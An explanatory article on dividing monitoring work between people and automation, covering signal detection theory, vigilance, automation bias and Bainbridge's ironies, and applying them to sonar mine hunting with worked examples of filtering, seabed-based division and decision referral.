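# Sharing tasks between people and automation in mine detection, air traffic control and stock monitoring

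## Why dividing a monitoring task is hard

Task allocation, also called function allocation, means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. This is unusually difficult in monitoring work, where the job is to notice a rare event among many ordinary ones. A naval sonar analyst searches pictures of the seabed for mines among rocks and scrap. An air traffic controller has to notice when two aircraft will not pass each other safely, though nearly all of them will. A trading supervisor at a financial firm watches thousands of ordinary orders for the few sent by a faulty program or a dishonest trader. Each of them works with software that scans the same data, so someone has to decide whether the person or the software does the searching, which of them judges what is found, and which acts on it.

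"Submarine mine detection" here means finding explosive mines in the water or on the seabed with sonar, which locates objects from the echoes of sound pulses. It does not mean hunting submarines. "Stock monitoring" covers both watching trades in shares and tracking goods in a shop. A detection aid is software that scans data and marks possible targets for a person. In sonar, this is called automatic target recognition. The mark it puts on the display is a cue.

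### Fitts's list and the ten levels of automation

Two founding texts on task allocation came from air traffic control and undersea work. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning equipment for the country's future air traffic system, paid for a study of what research on human abilities the system would need. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote it. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) argued that anyone who decides to build a piece of equipment has already answered the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" To help answer it, they drew up two lists, which later writers combined as "Fitts's list". The columns below are separate lists, so their rows do not correspond.

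| People did better | Machines of 1951 did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
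| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues hedged their comparison of people and machines from the start, since nobody could foresee what engineers would build later, and critics have since found faults in it that better machines would not fix. Their discussion of how to divide the work, which they left out of the table, has arguably aged better than the rest of the chapter. They considered four possible systems: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing certain critical functions, and control by people with good displays and computers to help them. They argued strongly against the human monitor. A controller who must take over in an emergency, they reasoned, needs to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it, and so has to stay alert throughout.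 But long stretches of inactivity make people bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep, so monitoring is one of the worst jobs to give someone who must stay alert.

From this they drew the working rule that machines should monitor people, the reverse of the usual rule. They wanted equipment that would stop anyone, in the air or on the ground, from breaking a basic safety rule, such as by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They noted that railways had long relied on men to move the trains and mainly on automatic devices to watch for collisions. They admitted exceptions, such as the men who monitored electrical substations, and listed the claim among the hypotheses that still needed testing. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in the foreword that readers might well dispute it.

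The undersea text came 27 years later from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for objects, recover them and handle them with mechanical arms. Their main interest was supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person gives a computer a goal, lets it work alone for a while, watches, and steps in when necessary. A scale of ten levels describes how much the person hands over. In the wording that later became standard, it runs:

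1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
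9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The important break falls between levels 5 and 6. If the person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the machine's choice goes ahead at level 6. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and that its inventors never meant it as a guide to design. Designers used it as one anyway, and Jamieson and Skraaning are among those who doubt that such scales predict how operators of real systems behave. The scale has lasted as a vocabulary for describing automation. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, uses it to place the decision-support tools then being introduced at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

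A single scale cannot describe a job whose parts are automated to different degrees. The software on a minehunter, for example, might do all of the searching and none of the destroying. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot. The examples in the table are simplified, but they show where the same stage occurs in different jobs.

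| Stage | Sonar mine hunting | Air traffic control | Share trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An underwater vehicle sweeps an area and records sonar images | Radar and aircraft transponders supply positions | Software collects orders and trades |
| Analysing it | Software marks objects that look like mines | Software predicts that two aircraft will come too close | Software flags orders that depart from the usual pattern |
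| Choosing an action | Inspect the object, destroy it or steer round it | Pick the aircraft that should turn or climb | Let the order through, block it or halt the program behind it |
| Carrying it out | Place and fire a charge | Transmit the instruction | Cancel the orders |

"Degree of automation" combines how many of the stages the machine performs with how little human approval it needs. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a point that matters more than the taxonomy. When a machine takes over the analysis stage, the person has a new task, judging the machine's analysis, and may or may not be good at it.

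### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

When a person or machine decides whether to report a target, there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a real target that is reported, and a miss is a real target that is not. A false alarm is a report when there is no target, and a correct rejection is a harmless item that is not reported. The hit rate is the share of real targets that are reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that are reported.

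Neither rate means much alone, because anyone can raise the hit rate to 100% by reporting everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s, deals with this by separating two things. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence, that targets produce more of it on average than harmless items do, and that the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

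d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. A low (liberal) criterion produces more hits and more false alarms than a high (conservative) one, but changing the criterion does not change d′.

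Take a detection aid for sonar that catches 90% of mines and wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects. Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93, which is respectable. Now suppose that one object in every 1,000 on the seabed is a mine. That share is the base rate. Among 1,000 objects the aid will flag, on average, 0.9 mines and 5% of the 999 harmless objects, which is about 50. So of roughly 51 alarms fewer than one is real:

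0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 0.018, or about 1 alarm in 57

Under 2% of the alarms here are true, a share called the positive predictive value, even though the aid's error rates look small. Harmless objects outnumber mines so heavily that false alarms from a small percentage of these objects far outnumber true alarms from a large percentage of the mines.

An engineer can try to fix this by changing the aid's criterion. The table shows three settings, with d′ held at 2.93 and 100 mines among 100,000 objects.

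| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms | Mines missed | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43% | 0.1% | about 140 | 57 | about 1 in 3 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | about 5,100 | 10 | about 1 in 57 |
| Liberal | 99% | 27% | about 27,500 | 1 | about 1 in 280 |

Every row is bad in its own way. To keep the 90% hit rate and have half the alarms be true, the aid would need a d′ of about 4.4, and that is a different sensor or a much better classifier. (The arithmetic assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Real detectors depart from this, particularly far out in the tails, so the exact figures would shift. The direction would not.)

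If the aid runs at the liberal setting and a person sorts the alarms, that person has 27,500 objects to inspect, nearly all of them rocks. Whether this division of the task works depends on how people respond to so many alarms when almost all are false.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the apparatus Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a blank white face by one equal step each second and, 12 times in 20 minutes, skipped a step. Participants only had to report the skips, which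 had a base rate of 1 in 100, higher than is usual for targets in mine hunting.

Over a two-hour session, detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies Press chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which reviewed the research for tank crews. Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break fully restored performance. Shalev notes that telling participants an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect.

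Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong in the observer, and they argue mainly in terms of signal detection theory. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, traces the disagreement to two findings from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal as time passed but did not lose sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity, measured as d′, declined. An early attempt to reconcile the findings proposed that slow displays shift the observer's criterion for reporting a signal, while fast ones also reduce sensitivity. The review questions the evidence for falling sensitivity, partly because many of the studies recorded few false alarms from which to calculate it. It gives weight to a simpler possibility, that observers spend part of the watch looking away or thinking about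 something else. Inattentive observers produce neither hits nor false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish statistically from a stricter criterion combined with a drop in d′.

The dispute matters in practice because each explanation calls for a different remedy. An observer whose criterion has risen could benefit from a cue to look again at a particular spot. Someone who has stopped looking at the screen needs a sound. If the observer has really lost sensitivity, only a rest or a clearer display will help.

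The size and timing of the decline in detection also depend on the task, and it doesn't always begin after thirty minutes. Experiments in the 1960s with complicated displays, in which a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, found little or no decline over several hours, although *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the observers missed many signals throughout. Work with three displays at once found a decline from the first signal onwards.

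People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in searches too short to tire them. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used the records of a mobile-phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden objects. The records covered millions of searches, which let them study objects far rarer than any laboratory could. Thirty of the game's 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. The players were not professional screeners and had much less at stake, but the mine in the worked example, at one in a thousand, falls in the range where they missed most items.

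The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets has two parts. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers hits and false alarms together, which suggests that searchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, and that they also give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. Both adjustments are sensible if all errors are equally serious. A searcher who says "nothing here" about every object on a seabed where one object in 1,000 is a mine is right 99.9% of the time. But missing a mine is far more serious than making an unnecessary inspection, and searchers learn much more on the job about how often mines occur than about how serious it is to miss one.

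### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People who work with an alarm respond to it in two separate ways: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it stays silent. False alarms mostly reduce compliance. An operator who has investigated fifty alarms that turned out to be rocks is slow to investigate the next one. Misses reduce reliance when the operator learns of them, and the operator goes back to checking everything by hand.

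In the worked example, both habits can look reasonable to the operator. An alarm from the aid raises the chance that an object is a mine from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 57, but an operator who dismisses any given alarm will still be right 56 times out of 57. If the aid doesn't mark an object, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,500. Skipping unmarked objects therefore saves a lot of work at very little risk per object, but the tenth of the mines that the aid fails to mark will stay on the seabed unless someone finds them another way.

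Automation bias is following a machine's advice without checking it against other available evidence. This failure to check distinguishes it from ordinary compliance or reliance. A controller who sees a conflict warning, checks the two tracks and then issues a turn has complied with the machine without bias. The controller would show bias by issuing the turn without looking at the tracks when they plainly showed the aircraft diverging. An analyst also shows bias by passing over a clear mine shape on the display because the software drew no box around it. When there is no other evidence, or no time to consult it, following the machine may be the best policy, even if the machine turns out to be wrong.

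A detection aid that performs well alone can therefore perform poorly when paired with a person. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modeled the person and the alarm as two noisy detectors whose errors partly coincide. The alarm prompts the person, who inspects the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers normally set the alarm's criterion to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because the pair's performance is highly sensitive to how the person checks alarms, which depends on how much else the person has to do. A setting that suits an analyst with an hour per image could give a controller handling a dozen aircraft more alarms than there is time to check. Their analysis is a model rather than a trial with operators, but it implies that testing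 the software alone does not show how well the software and the person will perform together.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used these difficulties to make a general case against the usual way of automating. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical production and power generation, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the experience that would prepare someone for either task.

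Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. After months of watching, the expert may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build and keep by using it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Finally, the operator has to know what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't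 have that time. Takeover is also likely to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so it requires more than average skill just when the operator has less.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's experiments that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". The experiments don't support so strong a claim, since Mackworth's participants lost only about a tenth of their detections in that time. But that loss is serious when a fault can destroy a plant, so the practical conclusion that an automatic alarm should do the watching still holds. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

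If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the original decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is strongest where the computer applies too many rules, or applies them too quickly, for a person to follow. It is weaker for tasks like sonar analysis, where an analyst with enough time can look at the same image as the software and may recognise something that the software could not.

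Bainbridge suggests several remedies without concluding that designers should automate less. Some are easy to apply, such as shutting the plant down automatically where a shutdown is simple and costs little, or having operators run it by hand for a short period in every shift. Others have awkward side effects. Staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would teach them not to trust the computer. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to concentrate on general strategies. In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later laboratory experiment with thirty people that supports the worry about operators taking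 over when automation fails. Having the machine execute the task helped most while the machine worked, but hurt recovery when it failed.

The paper's last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because people who rarely need to step in get little practice. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. A mine-hunting ship can usually wait while an analyst checks an image again. Aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a controller who has to take over from a machine must start with whatever understanding of the traffic the job has allowed them to build.

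## What job to give the algorithm in sonar mine hunting

Mine hunting has two phases, which *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification* (2017) calls "search-classify-map" and "reacquire-identify-neutralize". In the first, a ship or underwater vehicle records sonar images of a whole area, and an analyst, a detection aid or both go through them and map the objects that could be mines. In the second, a vehicle or diver returns to each mapped object, finds it again, looks closely enough to identify it, and disables or destroys it if it is a mine. An analyst can reject a false alarm in a few seconds during the first phase, but if it stays on the map, a vehicle or diver has to make a trip to check it. If a mine is left off the map, no vehicle or diver is sent to it.

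### What the analyst looks for

Most searches begin with sidescan sonar, which sends pulses of sound out to both sides as it moves forward and builds a picture of the seabed strip by strip. Analysts look for a bright highlight together with a dark shadow. The highlight is a strong echo from the side of an object facing the sonar, and the shadow is the area of seabed behind the object that the sound doesn't reach.

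The shadow can be the more useful half, because it is often bigger than the object. If the sonar is at height H above the bottom and an object of height h lies at horizontal distance R, then

shadow length = R × h ÷ (H − h)

An object half a metre high and 40 metres away casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long when the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed. The shadow also gives a rough profile of the object, which helps to tell a cylinder or a cone from a boulder. Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes of many successive pulses as if they came from one much longer instrument. Its images show finer detail and lose less of it with distance.

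How the crew runs the survey affects what an analyst can see later. Barrett (2008), in *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains that raising the sonar higher above the bottom widens the strip it covers but makes each object look smaller, and that moving it too fast leaves gaps. The seabed matters at least as much. The US Navy grades seabeds by how many objects other than mines lie on each square nautical mile: fewer than 15, 15 to 40, or more than 40. Old drums, refrigerators and cars can add days or weeks to clearing a port, because each one that looks like a mine needs a visit.

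The analyst goes through the sonar images and marks anything that might be a mine. *Method and apparatus for automatically identifying targets in sonar images*, an early patent for a detection aid, attributed analysts' frequent errors and omissions to the amount of data they had to review in a short time. If there is an older survey of the same place, analysts can save work by comparing the two and marking only what is new, a method called change detection. But the two surveys rarely line up exactly, because the sonar may have followed a different track or travelled at a different height, and its recorded positions contain small errors.

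### Why operators switched their aids off

Allen and Kessel (2002) reported that experienced Canadian operators switched off their detection aid. Allen and Kessel blamed both the algorithms and the division of work. They argued that an aid wholly subordinate to the operator has no job of its own. If the operator has to search every image anyway and makes the final decision on every mark, the whole search still gets done with the aid off.

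A hypothetical example shows how little such an aid may contribute. Suppose a survey produces 10,000 images, of which 20 contain a mine, and an operator working alone finds 80% of the mines, or 16. A mediocre aid catches 70% of the mines and wrongly marks 5% of the other images, so it marks 14 mines and about 499 harmless images. If its misses are independent of the operator's, the operator would have found about 11 of those 14 mines anyway. Only about three of the aid's 513 marks are on mines the operator would have missed, and they help only if the operator is willing to look again at something that seemed harmless the first time. The real contribution is probably even smaller, because sand or clutter that makes a mine hard for a person to spot will often make it hard for an algorithm to detect too.

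Allen and Kessel's remedy was a balance principle, under which the operator and the machine should each have responsibility that matches their ability. An algorithm that reliably recognises empty sand has too little responsibility if nobody uses those results. The mediocre aid above would have far too much if it cleared a shipping lane by itself, since it would leave six mines behind. An operator, however skilled, also has too much if they must answer for every mine in 10,000 images but have time to look properly at only 2,000.

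Their example of a good job for a mediocre detector is filtering images ahead of a narrow radio link. A vehicle collects far more images than the link can carry, and the operator can search only those that arrive. Suppose the link has room for 600 of the 10,000 images. If the vehicle sends 600 at random, they will contain on average 1.2 mines, and the operator will find about one. If it sends the 513 that the detector marked, they will contain 14 mines, and the operator will find about 11. The same detector helped little on the operator's own display, but it helps a great deal here because the operator cannot search the images before they are sent. The other six mines are in images that nobody will see until the vehicle comes back.

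A similar commercial arrangement now exists. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a company press release, announces that Bedrock's underwater vehicles run a recognition model on board. The model detects and classifies objects on the seabed, and people review its results during the survey.

### How algorithms compare with analysts

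To apply the balance principle, a navy needs to know how well its algorithms and its analysts perform. There is less evidence on this than one might expect for such an old question.

*Expect the Unexpected*, by Guerneve and Mignotte, credits a benchmark that Kessel and Myers published in 2005 with showing that algorithms could detect man-made objects better than expert operators. The benchmark used real sonar images of 234 mine-like objects, which the researchers had laid for the purpose, and 105 pieces of natural clutter. The human standard was the average of ten people's results, plotted as a curve of hit rate against false alarm rate, which is a sound way to compare detectors. But more than two thirds of the objects were man-made, so the test measured how well people and algorithms tell mine-like objects from clutter, which is only part of finding a rare mine on a long stretch of seabed.

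Barrett wanted to set a minimum standard for change detection software, but found that nobody had measured how well people detect changes. He pasted pictures of a crab pot, a lobster pot and a cement block into a cleaned-up sonar image to make ten pairs of "before" and "after" pictures, then asked people to find the two new objects in each pair. Thirty-one people, students at the school and members of the public, returned the survey. They found 87% of the new objects of the largest type, but only 30% and 37% of the other two types. Clutter had an erratic effect, with people finding 52% of the new objects at the highest density and 89% at one of the middle densities. Barrett's statistical model fitted the results much better when it accounted for differences between participants.

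The people tested were not trained analysts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a navy's own staff would perform. The differences between individuals matter more, since an algorithm that beats the average person may still do worse than a good one. The same caution applies to *Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images* (Chacko and Grabert, 2024), which compared a neural network with a single experienced operator. The network had the higher false alarm rate, but it classified an image in a fraction of a second. Chacko and Grabert describe it as more liberal than the operator, a bias an engineer can correct by resetting the criterion. If its sensitivity was also lower, the network would need better training or data.

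Speed is the algorithms' clearest advantage. Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that it was their main attraction for the US Navy, which wanted to counter Iranian mines more quickly. In *Deep Mix*, a Finnish team, Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues (2025), combined two kinds of neural network to make the first pass through sidescan images several times faster than a sonar operator working alone. They concluded that the system would need more data and further signal analysis to detect the most difficult targets reliably. A fast first pass is still useful as long as someone or something else is responsible for the hard cases.

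Accuracy has improved a good deal too. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) tested large neural networks on images from three places with different seabeds. They trained each network on two of the places and tested it on the third, which is a fairer test than using more images of a familiar seabed. Sonar researchers had mostly kept their networks small because they feared a large one would memorise the few labelled images available. In these tests, larger networks usually did better and almost never did noticeably worse. Starting from networks already trained on ordinary photographs also helped.

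Moore and colleagues scored the networks by F1, which combines the hit rate and the positive predictive value and is high only if both are. The best network scored about 92 out of 100, while two smaller networks from earlier sonar research scored about 70. This is a large improvement, but the score depends on the base rate. Moore and colleagues had removed harmless images until there were about 30 for every 7 targets. A network with a hit rate and a positive predictive value of 92% on that mixture has a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. With 159 harmless images for each target, the ratio in the set they used to check the training, the same network would raise about three false alarms for every true one. That may be good enough for a filter, but only about a quarter of its alarms would be real, compared with 92% on the thinned mixture. The scores also leave out any mines missed by the older,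 simpler detector that picked out the patches of seabed for the networks to classify.

Steiniger, in *Transformers and Ensembles for Object Detection in Sidescan Sonar Images*, reached a true-positive rate of up to 99.5% with one network. The job such a network could do depends on how many false alarms it raises at that rate and whether the rate holds on other seabeds.

The best job for the algorithm also depends on whether the mines look like the ones in its training images. Guerneve and Mignotte, of the sonar software company SeeByte, trained the same network in two ways. One version learned only from mines, as is usual, and the other from a wide range of man-made objects, including anchors, tyres, lobster traps and wrecks. On 40 real images of assorted man-made objects, the version trained only on mines had a hit rate that was on average 30% lower. The other version found several objects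 that were not in its training images, such as a bicycle, an aeroplane and a triangular mine, but it gave more false alarms on rocky seabeds, where it marked angular stones.

A specialist algorithm can take responsibility for the mine types it knows, but an enemy may lay others. Somebody still has to look for those, because retraining the algorithm on new data takes time that a mission may not have. SeeByte's *Artificial Intelligence in the Underwater Battlespace* makes the related point that a mission depends more on people and machines working well together when the application is less specific and the data are more varied.

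None of these results shows that a current algorithm can find mines better than a trained analyst at a realistic base rate. Moore and colleagues compared networks only with one another. But the algorithms are good enough for some jobs that don't require them to beat an analyst at everything, the simplest of which is discarding images.

### Discarding images before anyone looks

With the same 10,000 images and 20 mines, the machine this time discards 8,000 images as empty and passes 2,000 to the analyst. It makes one serious mistake by discarding an image that contains a mine. The analyst used to find 80% of the mines, or 16 of 20. To do better than that, the analyst now has to find more than 16 of the remaining 19 (16 ÷ 19 is just over 84%).

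| Mines the machine discards | Mines left for the analyst | Share the analyst must find to equal 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 19 | 84% |
| 2 | 18 | 89% |
| 3 | 17 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% |

If the machine discards more than four mines, the analyst cannot make up the loss.

The analyst might improve enough, for two reasons. With the same number of hours, the analyst can spend five times as long on each image. Mines are also less rare in the smaller pile, at about 1 image in 105 instead of 1 in 500, which should help if rarity affects analysts as it did the players of the luggage-screening game. Neither reason guarantees that the analyst will reach 84%. If the analyst still finds 80%, the split finds about one fewer mine (15.2 instead of 16) and saves four fifths of the work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the analyst uses the time saved.

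The machine in this example keeps 95% of the mines and about 20% of the harmless images. This gives a d′ of about 2.5, lower than the 2.93 of the aid in the earlier worked example. It would be a nuisance if used to raise alarms, because it would produce about 100 false alarms for every mine, but as a filter it would still cut the number of images people have to inspect by about 80%.

It also matters which mine the machine loses. If the analyst would have missed that mine anyway, they can still find the same 16 without improving, and that is already 84% of the remaining 19. Shared blind spots therefore do less harm in a filter than in an aid that works alongside the operator, because such an aid is meant to catch the mines the operator misses.

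*A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects* (Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, that gives some support to the idea of filtering. Participants saw small pieces of sonar image for a fifth of a second each, while sensors recorded the brain signals that show when someone has noticed something of interest. According to R&D World, they all performed better on images that a computer vision algorithm had screened first than on the full set, and best on the algorithm's most conservative selection. Some also did better than the algorithm alone. Analysts don't normally work at five images a second, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to ordinary practice.

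A filter can also come after another algorithm. Steiniger, Schroder and Stoppe, in *Reducing the false alarm rate of a simple sidescan sonar change detection*, used a neural network to sort the apparent changes between two surveys into objects and non-objects. In their most complex scenario, it produced 57.5% fewer false alarms than another filtering method, which would leave people fewer to check.

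An analyst can reject a filter's false alarms, but nobody sees the images it discards, so its worst mistake, discarding a mine, goes unnoticed. Spot checks don't help much. If one of the 8,000 discarded images contains a mine, an analyst who checks 500 of them at random has about a 6% chance of coming across it. A sample with no mines is therefore likely whether or not the filter has missed one.

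A better test is to lay dummy mines in known positions and count how many the filter keeps. But to be 95% confident that the filter loses no more than one mine in 20, a navy would have to lay 59 dummies and see the filter keep them all. The result would apply only to that kind of mine on that kind of seabed.

### Dividing the images by seabed

The algorithm and the analyst can each take a share of the images instead of working on the same ones in sequence. One way to divide the images is by the difficulty of the seabed. Flat sand with a few objects on it is easy for an algorithm, while rocks and ripples produce false alarms.

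Researchers in Belgium tried this with sidescan and synthetic aperture images from real mine countermeasures exercises on the Belgian continental shelf. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes how they mapped the seabed's lacunarity, a measure of how uneven and full of gaps a texture is, to show where objects would be easy or hard to recognise. They used the map to divide the images between operator and computer. A companion paper, *Underwater threat recognition*, adds image resolution, in three classes of pixel size (up to 5 centimetres, 5 to 10, and larger). Both papers conclude that algorithms can extend and complement operators' work, and that the operator should be an integral part of the recognition process.

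Dividing the work by area lets the analyst know in advance which areas are theirs and plan time for them. It also gives the machine a job of its own, as Allen and Kessel wanted, in the places where it performs best. But it treats everything within an area alike, so the machine gets even a well-disguised mine on smooth sand, and the analyst spends time on an obvious one among rocks.

To choose how to divide the work between person and computer, a navy needs to compare what each division achieves for the same amount of human effort. *On human perception and automatic target recognition* (Williams, Couillard and Dugelay, 2014), from NATO's research centre, makes this comparison using data from a real mine search at sea. The researchers had people act as operators and plotted recognition performance against operator effort for several divisions of labour. The plot is more informative than a single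 accuracy figure for each system, because one division may be best when an analyst has an hour for the survey and another when there is a whole day. A navy can look up the amount of effort it has available. Williams and colleagues argued that navies could adopt their strategies in existing systems at little cost or risk, without automating anything else first.

### Referring the doubtful cases

The work can also be divided more finely, image by image. The algorithm estimates the probability that each image contains a mine, classifies the images with high or low probabilities itself, and refers the rest to a person. The best choice of the two cut-offs depends on how busy that person is.

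Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification*, worked out how to do this when people make more mistakes the more cases they receive. Let p be the machine's probability that an object is a target. If the machine decides, it picks whichever answer has the lower expected cost. Saying "harmless" risks a miss and costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. Saying "target" risks a false alarm and costs (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a false alarm. If a person decides, the expected cost depends on that person's hit rate H and false alarm rate F, and these depend on w, the number of cases referred. The difference between the two costs is the referral index:

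R(p, w) = min[p × M, (1 − p) × A] − [p × (1 − H(w)) × M + (1 − p) × F(w) × A]

If referring a case carries a penalty, the index falls by that amount. A high index means the person is likely to save a lot by taking over the case. Kaza and colleagues proved that, for any workload w, it is best to refer the w cases with the highest index. But each additional case makes the person a little worse at all the others. The program therefore repeats the calculation for every possible workload and keeps the one with the largest total saving.

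They measured how people's error rates change with workload using a simulated radar screen rather than sonar. Participants had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or non-hostile, by following a decision tree that gives 87% hits and 4.6% false alarms if used correctly. Each object took about 12 seconds, so they had time for about ten. The system labelled any leftover objects more or less by tossing a coin. A simple model, in which people follow the tree for the first ten objects and chance decides the rest, came within 0.1 of the measured hit and false alarm rates. Combined with the costs in the experiment, 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm, the model gives these cut-offs:

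| Objects referred in two minutes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Referral pays if the machine's probability is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87% | 5% | 3% and 83% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 9% and 75% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 15% and 68% |

As the workload rises, the range of probabilities at which an object is worth referring to a person narrows at both ends. An object with a 5% chance of being hostile is better left to the machine when the person is overloaded, even though it would be worth referring if they had time.

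In mine hunting, a miss is far worse relative to a false alarm, which lowers both cut-offs. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an unhurried analyst would examine images with a probability of containing a mine between about 0.05% and 7%. Above 7%, it would be better to send a vehicle to look than to ask an analyst. When one image in 500 contains a mine, an image about which the algorithm has no evidence has a probability of 0.2%, which is above the lower cut-off, so it should go to the analyst. The algorithm therefore needs positive evidence that an image is empty before discarding it.

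Kaza and colleagues then tested the method on a second group of people, with batches of 30 objects. The machine used a cruder decision tree, with 81% hits and 18% false alarms. In half of the rounds it referred seven objects chosen at random, and in the other half it used the index to choose them and seldom referred more than nine. Among the 14 participants included in the analysis, the error penalty was clearly lower with the index. However, random referral is a weak baseline, and deciding unfinished objects by coin toss makes overload look worse than it would if the machine's own guess were used.

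A simulation in the same paper may be more useful to someone designing a real system. It included a third policy, which always referred the same number of cases but used the index to choose them. This policy did almost as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from picking the right cases. A navy could therefore give its analysts a steady workload and lose very little, at least where the number of doubtful cases doesn't vary much from one batch to the next.

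The mathematics assumes that, among targets and among non-targets, the machine's evidence is independent of the person's. This is optimistic for sonar, because the machine and the analyst look at the same image, and a half-buried mine may leave the analyst as unsure as the machine was. Referral would then save less than the index predicts. Another vehicle pass from a different angle might be worth more than having an analyst review the same image.

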